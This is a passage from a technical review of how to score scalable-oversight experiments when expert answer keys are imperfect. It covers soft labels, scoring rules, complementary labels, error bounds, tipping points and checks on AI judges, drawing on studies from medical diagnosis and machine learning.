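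*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images that AI models consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' agreement with the label fell from a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these, which the paper attributes to the images' intrinsic difficulty. But the dermatologists' agreement with one another fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. The two kinds of kappa aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that, for some images, several dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the label. This could happen because the image is misleading or because the label is wrong.

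### Expected accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest way to score a verdict against a soft label is to award the probability that the label gives to the overseer's answer. On a 70/30 item, she gets 0.7 of a mark for the majority answer and 0.3 for the other. The average over all items is her expected accuracy, which is the score she would get, on average, if the experimenter drew each item's key from its probabilities.

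The highest possible expected accuracy is the average of each item's largest answer probability. If 600 of 1,000 items have unanimous labels and 400 have 70/30 labels, the ceiling is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. Unlike the ceiling under a single-answer key, this is the score of an overseer who always picks the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vote shares predict experts' scores. Five radiologists labelled each of 500 chest X-rays for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. The study then scored three other radiologists against those labels. The three matched the first five 95% of the time when the five were unanimous. When the five split 3–2, the three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the vote share predicts.

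Split votes can also hide large differences in skill. On the task of spotting medical devices in the X-rays, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 on unanimous items, more than 22 points above the scores of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On items where the vote split 3–2, it fell to 0.72, while four AI models averaged 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. In an oversight experiment, separate scores would show whether two protocols score alike because they are equally good or because the reference can't distinguish them.

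Stutz and colleagues treated the soft label itself as uncertain. From the dermatologists' rankings, they drew 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for each case. They counted how often the most likely diagnosis was among the three that an AI model ranked highest out of 419 conditions. In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between melanoma and a benign growth of blood vessels. A model that left out melanoma was right in 70% of the draws under one statistical method and 52% under another. A model that listed both was right in at least 99% under either method.

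At least a quarter of cases had significant uncertainty about the leading diagnosis, and a model's overall accuracy could differ by up to four points between the most and least favourable draws. The results also depended on how much the researchers chose to trust the dermatologists, and they could not determine the right level of trust from the data.

### How uncertain the ceiling is

With only a few experts per item, raw vote shares overstate the ceiling. Suppose the experts in some field would divide 60/40 on every item, so the true ceiling is 60%. If three of them label each item, they will be unanimous by chance on 28% of items and split 2–1 on the rest. The largest vote share then averages 76%, and with ten experts per item it still averages 65%.

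*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much the ceiling depends on the correction for this bias. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, averages 3.4 annotators per text. With the labels grouped into seven emotions, the estimated ceiling was 74.2% using raw vote shares and 60.9% using a method designed for small samples. A widely used classifier scored 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first estimate and slightly above the second.

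Inoshita also estimated the share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid, and got figures from 38% to 103% depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling is too low or that something has leaked from the test data. The only claim that held under every check was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. That figure still depends on these annotators, because the ceiling measures how well anyone could predict their labels, not how well anyone could predict what the writer felt.

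Careless labelling lowers the estimated ceiling because it looks like ambiguity. In a separate dataset of ironic and sincere remarks, the estimated unavoidable error rate was 21% to 26%. A statistical adjustment for careless labels reduced the lower estimate to 14%, almost the same as for judgements of offensiveness. An experimenter who reports that overseers have "reached the human ceiling" should therefore give a range for the ceiling and say how many experts labelled each item.

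### From vote shares to probabilities of being correct

The X-ray study shows that a vote share roughly predicts what another expert will say. It doesn't follow that the majority answer is right with the same probability. Suppose the ten lawyers work independently, each has the same chance of being right, and both answers are equally likely in advance. The odds in favour of the seven are then

(*a* / (1 − *a*))⁷⁻³

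where *a* is one lawyer's accuracy. If each lawyer is right on 60% of such questions, the majority is right with a probability of 84%. If each is right on 70%, the probability is 97%.

The independence assumption matters here as much as it did in latent class models. If the seven lawyers all repeat one textbook and the three repeat another, there are only two independent opinions. If the books are equally reliable, the majority answer has a 50% chance of being right.

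Soft labels are calibrated if, among items on which an answer has a probability of 70%, that answer is right 70% of the time. To check this, the experimenter has to collect items with similar labels and find the true answers, by careful re-marking or from later events. With 100 verified items in the 70% group, the estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If the majority answer is right on 85% of them, the experimenter should change the label to 85/15 for similar items. The inverse-rank weights used for skin diagnoses need the same check, since a condition with half the total weight may not be present in half of such cases.

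### An overseer who knows more than the experts

Even calibrated soft labels penalise an overseer who knows more than the experts. Take a large set of two-answer items, all with calibrated 70/30 labels. An overseer who always picks the majority answer is right on 70% of them and has an expected accuracy of 70%. An overseer who is always right picks the majority answer on 70% of the items, earning 0.7 each time, and the minority answer on the other 30%, earning 0.3. Her expected accuracy is

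0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

| Overseer | True accuracy | Score against the majority answer | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the majority answer | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Right on 70% of items, whether or not the majority is right | 70% | 58% | 53.2% |
| Always right | 100% | 70% | 58% |

Expected accuracy is correct for the first overseer because her answers contain no information beyond the label. The other two sometimes know when the majority is wrong, but a scorer can't confirm this from the label. With the soft label, the majority-follower still leads the perfect overseer by 12 points, down from 30 with a majority-vote key.

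Whether this matters depends on why the experts disagreed. If some made mistakes, a good protocol may well help an overseer find the right answer, and soft labels will hide its success. If the evidence is inconclusive, nobody who sees only that evidence can be right every time, so the case in the third row can't occur unless the overseer's AI assistant has information the experts lacked, such as the missing page of the contract.

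Prediction-powered inference can correct the score if the experimenter can get true answers for a random sample of the test questions. The overseer's expected accuracy replaces her measured score in the earlier formula.

### Overseers who state probabilities

Expected accuracy gives the same credit to an overseer who is 51% sure of an answer and one who is 99% sure. Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities from their participants, and two standard rules can score such responses. If the overseer gives answer *k* a probability of *p*ₖ, her Brier score on an item is

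Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The log score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to the right answer. Lower is better for both.

To use either rule with a soft label, the experimenter calculates the score for each possible answer and averages the results using the label's probabilities. If the label gives answer *k* a probability of *q*ₖ, the expected Brier score is

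Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + (1 − Σ *q*ₖ²)

The first term is the distance between the overseer's probabilities and the label's. The second depends only on the label, so the overseer scores best by stating the label's own probabilities. On a 70/30 item, the second term is 0.42, which is the lowest possible score.

| Probability the overseer gives to the majority answer | Brier score, majority answer as key | Expected Brier score, 70/30 label | Expected log score, 70/30 label |
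|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.39 |

An overseer scored against the majority answer does better by claiming near certainty than by honestly reporting 70%. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that single labels disadvantage medical AI models that express uncertainty. It notes that even examining tissue under a microscope, the usual gold standard for skin disease, produces only moderate agreement.

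Feedback from majority-vote labels can also cause overconfidence, since the majority answer is marked right every time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested adjustments for this on about 25,000 skin images with nine simulated dermatologists each. After a standard adjustment, one model's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 18.7%. An adjustment designed for ambiguous labels cut this to 9.3%. The simulated dermatologists' mistakes depended only on the disease, not on how clear the image was, so results with real dermatologists could differ.

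Neither scoring rule gives an overseer credit for knowing more than the experts. If she gives 99% to the true answer every time, her expected Brier score on the 70/30 items is 0.82 and her expected log score is 1.94, both worse than if she had answered 50% throughout. The log score penalizes her more heavily, and it becomes infinite if she gives 100% to one answer when the label gives the other any probability.

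### When several answers are acceptable

If a question has more than one defensible answer, asking each expert to pick only one loses information. A 7–3 vote could come from seven experts who would accept only "yes" and three who would accept only "no". It could also come from ten experts who would all accept either answer, seven of whom happened to choose "yes". An overseer who answers "no" contradicts most of the experts in the first case and none of them in the second.

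Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. The experimenter can then credit any answer that at least a chosen share of raters would accept. Guerdan and colleagues proved that response sets can't be recovered from single choices unless the options already cover every combination, for example by including "both are reasonable".

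They illustrated the problem by comparing five AI models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Each human rater had chosen one option, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. They treated a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label, and checked how often each judge would make the same decision as the raters about whether to allow it.

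| Assumed share of the combined group who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Simple agreement with the raters' most common choice always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At an assumed 30%, Claude's decisions matched the raters' about a third less often than Mistral Small's did. But a measure based on response sets selected Mistral Small at 0% and did much worse there. Neither measure was better in both cases, so the choice of judge can depend on the assumed percentage, which the raters were never asked about.

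In the team's simulations, forcing raters to choose one answer usually distorted the ranking of judges more than rater error did. The simulations assumed that judges didn't share the raters' errors, so the finding doesn't extend to an overseer who does, for example because both learned from the same textbook. Collecting one rating per item, with options for every combination of answers, worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three forced choices per item, and took less labour.

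An oversight experiment could let its experts choose "both answers are defensible" or "the material doesn't settle this", as well as the ordinary answers. This would distinguish most ambiguous items from errors in the answer key. The comparison between protocols should then exclude two-answer items on which both answers earn a mark, since no overseer can get them wrong.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

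Sometimes no expert can answer the question, but several can each eliminate an option. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. Machine-learning researchers call such a judgement a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate accuracy from these labels.

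Each item has *K* options, and each option has its own specialist. For every item, the experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct option, while a "no" rules out one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Suppose the overseer's true accuracy is *a*. When she is right, she never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. When she is wrong, she has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that it is the one ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). The share of items on which she avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

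*q* = 1 − (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1)

and rearranging gives

*a* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, an overseer who avoids the ruled-out option 91.7% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.917 − 2 = 75%. The estimate holds even if one wrong option is especially tempting, because the experimenter chose the specialist at random. The method needs at least three options, since ruling out one of two gives the answer.

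Ruling out an option provides less information than naming the answer. With *K* options and an overseer of accuracy *a*, the experimenter needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* rulings to match the precision of one full answer. The overseer above needs 3.7, so 1,000 rulings give a margin of about five points, compared with under three for 1,000 full answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the number of rulings needed rises to 71.

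If every specialist is reliable, 1,000 four-option items should produce about 250 full answers and 750 rulings. The experimenter can estimate accuracy from each group and average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. For the 75% overseer, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about four points.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on AI models, using rulings generated from known answers. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, full answers gave an estimated accuracy of 70.4% (standard error 1.0 points), rulings gave 68.8% (1.1 points) and the weighted average gave 69.7% (0.7 points). The method did poorly on a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries. Even with 15 rulings for every full answer, the rulings gave an estimate of 10.8% (standard error 16.5 points), while the full answers gave 19.4% (7.1 points).

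These tests confirm the arithmetic, but no specialist took part, so they can't show how often real specialists would be wrong. Yin and colleagues list biased or uncertain experts and overlapping fields as matters for further work. The effect of simple mistakes can be worked out from the same reasoning. If a fraction *f* of the rulings eliminate the right answer, independently of the overseer's errors, the expected estimate is

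*f* + *a*(1 − *Kf*)

Suppose every specialist replies wrongly 5% of the time when asked whether one option on a four-option item is right. Out of 1,000 replies, 725 are "no", and about 12 of these (1.7%) eliminate the right answer. The other 275 are "yes", and about 37 of these (14%) are wrong, because the experimenter asks about a wrong option three times as often as about the right one. For an overseer with a true accuracy of 75%, the estimated accuracy would be about 72% using the "no" replies and 66% using the "yes" replies.

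Specialists who say "no" whenever they are unsure would distort the estimate more. If they reject 30% of the cases that belong to them but never claim one that doesn't, 9% of the rulings eliminate the right answer, and the estimate from the rulings falls to 57%. The full answers would still give about 75% if the rejected cases were no harder than the rest, so a large gap between the two estimates is a useful sign of this problem.

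An overseer who shares the specialists' mistakes gets too high an estimate instead. If she is wrong on every item where a specialist eliminated the right answer, she never loses credit because of the specialists' mistakes, and her estimated accuracy from the same rulings is 84%. Allowing specialists to answer "not sure" would prevent some false rulings, but they would probably use it most on hard items, so the score would mainly reflect the easier ones.

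## Setting bounds when the error rate is unknown

An experimenter who cannot measure how often overseer and key err together can still work out how far a score might be from the truth. She needs only an upper limit on the key's error rate. For two-answer items, rearranging the earlier formula for shared errors gives

*a* = *m* + *e* − 2*r*

The overseer may repeat anywhere from none to all of the key's errors. True accuracy therefore lies between *m* − *e* and *m* + *e*, where *m* is the measured accuracy and *e* is the largest share of items the key could have wrong. If protocol A's overseers score 70% and the key is wrong on at most 10% of items, their true accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Anything the experimenter knows about shared errors narrows the range.

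| Share of the key's errors that the overseers repeat | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything from none to all | 60% to 80% |
| At least as many as independent errors would produce | 60% to 75% |
| At least half | 60% to 70% |
| At most half | 70% to 80% |

The assumption in the second row is often reasonable, since hard items and shared sources usually make errors overlap more than they would by chance. The upper end of its range is the figure from the correction for independent errors. On open questions, where two mistakes rarely match, the range is 70% to 80% without any assumption about overlap.

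The earlier sample of 200 re-marked items, with 20 key errors, put the upper limit on *e* at 14.9%, which widens the range in the first row to 55–85%. The random choice of items widens it by about three more points at each end.

### Bounds in medical testing

Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. Obradović (2022) applied it to sensitivity and specificity in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, and proved that his ranges are the smallest possible without assumptions about how the two tests' errors are related. In one example, a new test agrees with a 90%-accurate reference on 90% of patients. Its sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so it may be better than the reference. Conventional scoring cannot show this because it treats the reference as perfect.

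Obradović then assumes what he calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. Two tests that use swabs from the same part of the nose would behave like this, since both will miss the infection if the swabs pick up no virus. With this assumption, which is the same as the one in the third row of the table, the range in the example shrinks to between 80% and 90%.

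The ranges can be narrow enough to settle a practical question. In the final results of the manufacturer's study, BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test had found. Obradović assumed that PCR itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive. Under these assumptions, BinaxNOW's true miss rate was 23.9% if it caught none of the infections that PCR missed. It could not have caught many of them, because it was rarely positive when PCR was negative, so its true miss rate was at least 20%, which is still above the published figure.

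Bounds can also handle an answer key that is wrong more often about one answer than the other. In the earlier software example, the overseer called 700 of 1,000 programs sound. The tests wrongly failed 4% of sound programs and wrongly passed 16% of faulty ones, which implied that 500 programs were sound. Without assuming independence, Obradović's formulas put the overseer's accuracy at 82.4% to 100% on sound programs and 42.4% to 60% on faulty ones. The true figures were 95% and 55%.

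These two accuracies cannot vary independently. The overseer gave exactly 700 "sound" verdicts, so each extra sound program she recognised means one fewer faulty program she approved. Emerson and colleagues sketched separate ranges in 2018, and Obradović worked out which pairs of values are possible together. In this case, the possible pairs give an overall accuracy between 62.4% and 80%. They also show that she approved at least 200 of the 500 faulty programs, regardless of how her errors overlap with those of the tests.

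If the reference's error rates are known only roughly, Obradović repeats the calculation for every value the experimenter considers possible and reports all the results together.

### How many wrong keys would erase a lead?

Suppose protocols A and B score 70% and 78% on the same 1,000 two-answer items, and the key is wrong on at most 100. From the scores alone, B's true lead could be anywhere from −12 to 28 points. It would be −12 if the key had 100 errors and B's overseers repeated all of them while A's repeated none, and 28 if A's repeated all of them and B's repeated none.

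The item-level results narrow the range to −12 to 20 points. The protocols gave different verdicts on 200 items, with B alone matching the key on 140 and A alone on 60, so B cannot be more than 20 points ahead. The range still includes zero, so either protocol could be better.

A tipping point is more useful here. Each wrong key among B's 140 items gave B a mark that A deserved, so correcting it reduces B's lead by two marks. Each wrong key among A's 60 items increases B's lead by two when corrected. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of wrong keys in the two groups,

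true lead = 80 − 2(*x* − *y*) items

The lead vanishes if wrong keys on B's items outnumber those on A's by 40. In general, the difference needed to erase a lead is half the measured lead, counted in items. If the key had fewer than 40 errors in total, the lead would remain however they were distributed.

A reader can compare the tipping point of 40 items with what she knows about the experiment. If the key's 100 errors were spread evenly over the test, about 14 would fall on B's items and 6 on A's, an excess of 8. For the excess to reach 40, at least 29% of the keys on B's items would have to be wrong. That would be surprising if B's overseers worked without AI, but much less so if their assistant had learned from the textbook behind the key. In the earlier case where protocol A's overseers copied from such an assistant, A's false lead of 2.8 points had a tipping point of 14 items, and the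 copying had produced an excess of 64.

Sampling error somewhat reduces the number of wrong keys needed to undermine B's lead. With 1,000 items, the measured lead has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so an excess of 27 wrong keys would be enough to make it statistically insignificant.

Experts might need to re-mark only a small sample to tell whether the errors reach the tipping point. If they re-mark a random 50 of B's 140 items and find 4 wrong keys, the 95% interval for the error rate is 3.2% to 18.8%, or at most about 26 wrong keys among the 140. In that case, B did better on these 1,000 items even if all the keys on A's items are right, provided the experts' judgements are sound.

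### Simulating the unknowns

Bounds treat the most extreme case as seriously as the most likely one. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis lets the experimenter say which values she finds more believable:

1. Choose a probability distribution for *e*, based on re-marking or on published error rates.
2. Choose another for the share of the key's errors that the overseer repeats. Multiplying this share by *e* gives *r*.
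3. Draw a value from each, add random sampling error to *m*, and calculate *a*.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the median and the middle 95% of the results.

For protocol A, the distribution for *e* can come from the 20 errors in 200 re-marked items. If all error rates are treated as equally likely before seeing the data, the result is a Beta(21, 181) distribution, centred near 10%. The second distribution has to come from judgement. The table shows three choices, each treating every value in its range as equally likely.

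| Share of key errors repeated | Median accuracy | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 70% | 59% to 81% |
| 25% to 75% | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| 50% to 100% | 65% | 58% to 71% |

The correction for independent errors gave 75%, with an interval of 71% to 79%. That interval is narrower because the correction treats the overlap as known. The experimenter should publish the distributions with the result, since a reader who suspects heavy copying will prefer the last row.

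The same method works for comparing protocols A and B. If their shares are drawn separately between 25% and 75%, with one value of *e* for both, B's eight-point lead becomes a deficit in about 3% of draws, before allowing for chance in the choice of items. Separate draws assume that the two shares are independent. If both protocols use the same assistant, their shares are probably similar and a reversal is less likely.

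Some draws may be impossible. If an overseer scores 95%, a draw in which the key is wrong on 15% of items and she repeats a fifth of those errors implies an accuracy of 104%. Epidemiologists run into this in quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how much measurement error could change a result. *17β-Hydroxysteroid dehydrogenases 1 and 2*, a study of possible markers for breast cancer recurrence, used pathologists' scores to estimate the error rates of an automated scoring system. For one marker, the validation data were so sparse that the correction produced negative numbers of patients, so the researchers added 100 patients to the validation sample. Discarding impossible draws is easier, but if there are many of them, the assumed error rates are probably wrong.

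### Limiting the error rates of an AI judge

A related method estimates the error rates from the data but restricts them to a plausible range. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often a model's responses fail a standard such as safety. They had human labels for a small set of responses and an AI judge's labels for a much larger one. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the three values that together make the observed labels most probable: the failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of good responses it wrongly flags. The last two must stay within set limits.

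The bounds come from the human-labelled responses. Suppose people label 100 responses and find 20 failures, of which the judge caught 16, and the judge also flagged 8 of the 80 good responses. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, which here would put the judge's catch rate between about 67% and 87% and its false-alarm rate between about 7% and 15%. More human labels would narrow both intervals.

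In their theory, the tightest possible limits fix the judge's error rates at exact values. If those values are correct, each judge-labelled response provides ρ² times as much information as a human-labelled one, where ρ is again the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. With ρ² at 0.5, 100 human labels and 1,000 judge labels are as informative as 600 human labels. If the error rates have to be estimated from the same data, those labels are only as informative as about 183 human labels, which is within the factor-of-two limit that Dorner and colleagues proved. But fixing the rates at wrong values creates a bias that more data won't remove. When only 10% of responses fail, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed catch rate.

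The practical gains were modest. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe model responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on the first dataset and 30% on the second. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed error rates but not limits estimated from the same labels used to fit the model.

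In an oversight experiment, the answer key would take the judge's role, marking the overseer's verdicts as successes or failures, and re-marked items would supply the human labels. The method doesn't need independent errors if the limits come from the overseer being scored, but limits taken from another overseer could be badly wrong. With independent errors, a key that is wrong on 10% of two-answer items marks 90% of wrong verdicts as failures. When protocol A's overseers copied the key's errors, it marked only 68% of them as failures, so limits of 85% to 95% would have excluded the true value.

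### Alarms that need no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel, whose three-rater algebra depended on uncorrelated errors, has also developed checks that require no assumptions about how errors are related. These checks can prove that a group of raters falls short of a chosen standard, but they can't estimate any rater's accuracy.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had three AI models judge whether another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems were correct. To meet the standard, a grader had to be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. Mistral Large called only 27 answers incorrect, so it could meet the standard only if fewer than 54 answers were actually incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo called only 47 correct, so it could meet the standard only if fewer than 94 were actually correct. Those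 limits add up to fewer than 148 answers, but there were 281, so at least one of the two graders must have failed.

Both graders had in fact failed. Against the true labels, Mistral Large caught 11% of the incorrect answers and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 48% of the correct ones. But the alarm did not sound when Mistral Large was paired with the third grader, Claude Haiku, because both would have passed under some possible answer key. A silent alarm is therefore weak evidence that the graders are good, since the alarm will never sound if they all make the same mistakes.

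Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends the alarm to three possible verdicts. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of MT-Bench's authors, compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses from that benchmark and chose the first, the second or a tie. The paper reports that the panel chose the first response 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. It also reports that the alarm would sound for any standard above 46% on every type of verdict. This threshold seems too low. If the true counts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of each type, so by this count the alarm can sound only for standards above two thirds.

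Corrada-Emmanuel's most useful suggestion for oversight experiments is that when experts disagree while building a key, the published paper should state what their disagreement implies about their accuracy. If two experts agree on 80% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other 20%, so their accuracies can't both exceed 90%. This gives a minimum for their errors, but bounding an overseer's score requires a maximum.

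### Showing that an overseer beats the experts

An upper bound on the experts' accuracy is enough to show that someone has beaten them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) compares an upper bound on the average expert's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the expert's upper bound, the model must be better than the average expert, even though nobody knows the true answers.

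The experts' limit comes from how often they agree with one another. If two experts are right on shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of items, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, both are right on at least *a*₁*a*₂. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least that high. Averaging over all pairs gives

average expert accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs)

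The strict version of the average includes each expert's perfect agreement with herself. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate version that leaves this self-agreement out and gives a smaller limit. If three independent experts are each right on 90% of two-answer items, any two of them agree on 82%. The approximate limit is then √0.82, or 90.6%, and the strict limit is 93.8%.

The model's lower limit is its score against the experts' majority answer. This limit requires a second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as any particular wrong answer. On items with two possible answers, this means the model repeats at most half of the key's errors. The last row of the first table shows this case, which is the opposite of Obradović's tendency to wrongly agree.

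Suppose an overseer is truly right on 97% of items, with errors independent of the experts'. The majority of three experts is right on 97.2%, so she scores 94.4% against it, above even the strict limit. The margin is small, and showing that it isn't due to chance would take far more than 1,000 items. The result would also compare her only with the average expert, and the panel's majority is still slightly more accurate than she is.

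Xu and colleagues applied the test to published models. The confidence scores below use the approximate limit. If both assumptions hold, each score is a lower bound on the chance that the model beat the average annotator.

| Task | Test items | Annotators per item | Strict / approximate limit | Model's score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 1,821 | 3 | 96.0% / 93.9% | StructBERT, 97.1% | 62% |
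| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10,000 | 5 | 90.4% / 87.9% | SemBERT, 91.9% | 99.99% |

The second assumption may fail because models trained on people's labels may learn the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the majority label is wrong on 5% of the sentence pairs and SemBERT repeats four fifths of those errors. Its true accuracy would be at most 88.9%, which is below the strict limit even though its 91.9% score is above it. With the approximate limit, a model that is worse than the average expert can even pass the test. In the three-expert example, the average expert is right on 90% of items. A model that is right on 89% but repeats all the majority's errors scores 91.8%, which is above the 90.6% limit.

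The first assumption is safer, because experts who share errors agree more often, which makes the limit higher and harder to beat. Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. Both assumptions held, but the second held only narrowly for one model, which gave the true answer 58% of the time when the workers' combined label for the shape was wrong.

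They recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of verified answers. Testing the second assumption requires a larger set when the key has few errors, because only the items the key gets wrong are informative. With a key set by the majority of three independent experts, a random sample of 200 items would contain about six of the majority's errors, too few to tell whether a model repeats more than half of them.

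## Choosing a method and judging whether medical corrections fit

The right remedy depends mostly on what the experimenter has besides the answer key. A 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues is organised in a similar way. It covers 209 articles on evaluating medical tests when some or all patients lack a perfect reference result, and sorts the methods into four groups.

| Situation in medicine | Methods found | Counterpart in an oversight experiment |
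|---|---|---|
| Only some patients have had the perfect test | 51 | Trusted experts re-mark some of the items |
| Researchers know how often an imperfect reference errs | 7 | An audit has measured the key's error rate |
| Patients have had several imperfect tests | 4 (discrepant analysis, latent class models, composites, expert panels) | Several experts, models or automatic checks answer the items |
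| Researchers use another design, such as trying the test on samples of known status | Not counted | Researchers plant faults for the overseer to find |

Medical researchers have rarely used most of the 51 methods in the first row. The review suggests that the methods may be too complex, or that the mathematicians who develop them may not be reaching the clinicians who need them.

### From the medical chart to an oversight experiment

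Umemneku Chikere (2020), in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*, gives a flowchart for choosing among these methods. The researcher works through four questions:

1. Is there a perfect test? If every patient has had it, score in the usual way. If only some have, adjust for the missing results, or give the other patients a second-best test and adjust for its errors too.
2. If there is no perfect test, do we know the reference's error rates? If so, use a correction.
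3. If not, can patients have several tests? If they can't, change the study design.
4. If they can, would a constructed reference be good enough? If so, use a composite or a panel. If not, use a latent class model or discrepant analysis.

An experimenter studying oversight should drop discrepant analysis, which is usually not recommended, according to the thesis. At the second step, the experimenter should also check whether the overseer and the answer key share errors, because a correction based on known error rates can fail if they do. Finally, the choice of method should depend on what the experimenter wants to estimate, as in this table.

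| What the experimenter has | One overseer's accuracy | Difference between two protocols | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts clearly more accurate than the key | Re-mark a random sample and use PPI++ | Re-mark the items on which the protocols' verdicts differ | Re-mark the items on which baseline, overseer and ceiling don't all agree |
| Several experts about as accurate as the key | Score against their majority answer, with a latent class model as a check | Score both protocols against that majority, with no AI vote | Score all three against that majority, using a ceiling from outside the panel |
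| Only the key and a plausible range for its error rate | Report bounds, or a correction if there is evidence of independent errors | Report the tipping point | Report the raw ratio with a separate ceiling, and say that it assumes the same *J* throughout |

The suggestion for PGR in the first row works because the ratio's numerator and denominator are both differences in accuracy. An item on which all three give the same verdict contributes nothing to either difference, so it can be left out. In the running example, if the three make their errors independently, about 585 of 1,000 items remain. Re-marking a random sample of those would be enough, provided the re-markers are clearly more accurate than the ceiling.

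The experimenter must also know why some items went unchecked. If she re-marked every disagreement and one agreement in five, weighting corrects for the unchecked items, because she can read each item's chance of selection from the results file. Statisticians call such gaps "missing at random". Weighting doesn't help if the experts skip items they find too hard. Suppose a sample of 200 contains 160 easy items with 4 key errors and 40 hard items with 16, and the experts skip half of the hard ones. They would find about 12 errors in 180 items, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 10%. Counting the skipped keys first as all right and then as all wrong bounds the rate between 6% and 16%.

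Fitting a latent class model to only an overseer and a key requires prior information. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* shows that an analyst with two tests must supply this information for at least two of the five unknowns. For an overseer, those two could be the key's error rates for each true answer, taken from an audit of a similar key. The result then depends heavily on how similar the two keys are.

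### Where an overseer differs from a medical test

A test kit's error rate usually stays about the same from month to month, but an overseer may improve within a single session, and a developer may replace the overseer's AI assistant between experiments. Drew, Badio and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying the estimation of diagnostic testing accuracy over time*, address medical tests whose accuracy does change. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, correct for differences between the people who interpret tests as well as for an imperfect reference, which makes their problem one of the closest medical parallels to oversight.

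An overseer's learning during the test does not by itself make a correction wrong. If she is right on 65% of the first 500 items and 85% of the other 500, she scores 62% and then 78% against a key with 10% independent errors. Her average score of 70% still corrects to 75%, her true average. Prediction-powered inference would correct too little if the experts re-marked only early items, because they would find a shortfall of three points instead of five. The two-population latent class method would also be unreliable if she did one set of items before the other, since it assumes equal accuracy in both.

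Replacing the assistant is more serious, because the new one may share different errors with the key. When an AI judge in Fiedler's simulations had a *J* of 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's, correcting both with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than the raw marks did. Experimenters should therefore keep one version of the assistant throughout, shuffle the items and withhold the keyed answers. If they later test a new assistant on the same items, they can reuse the experts' re-marked answers to measure the errors it shares with the key.

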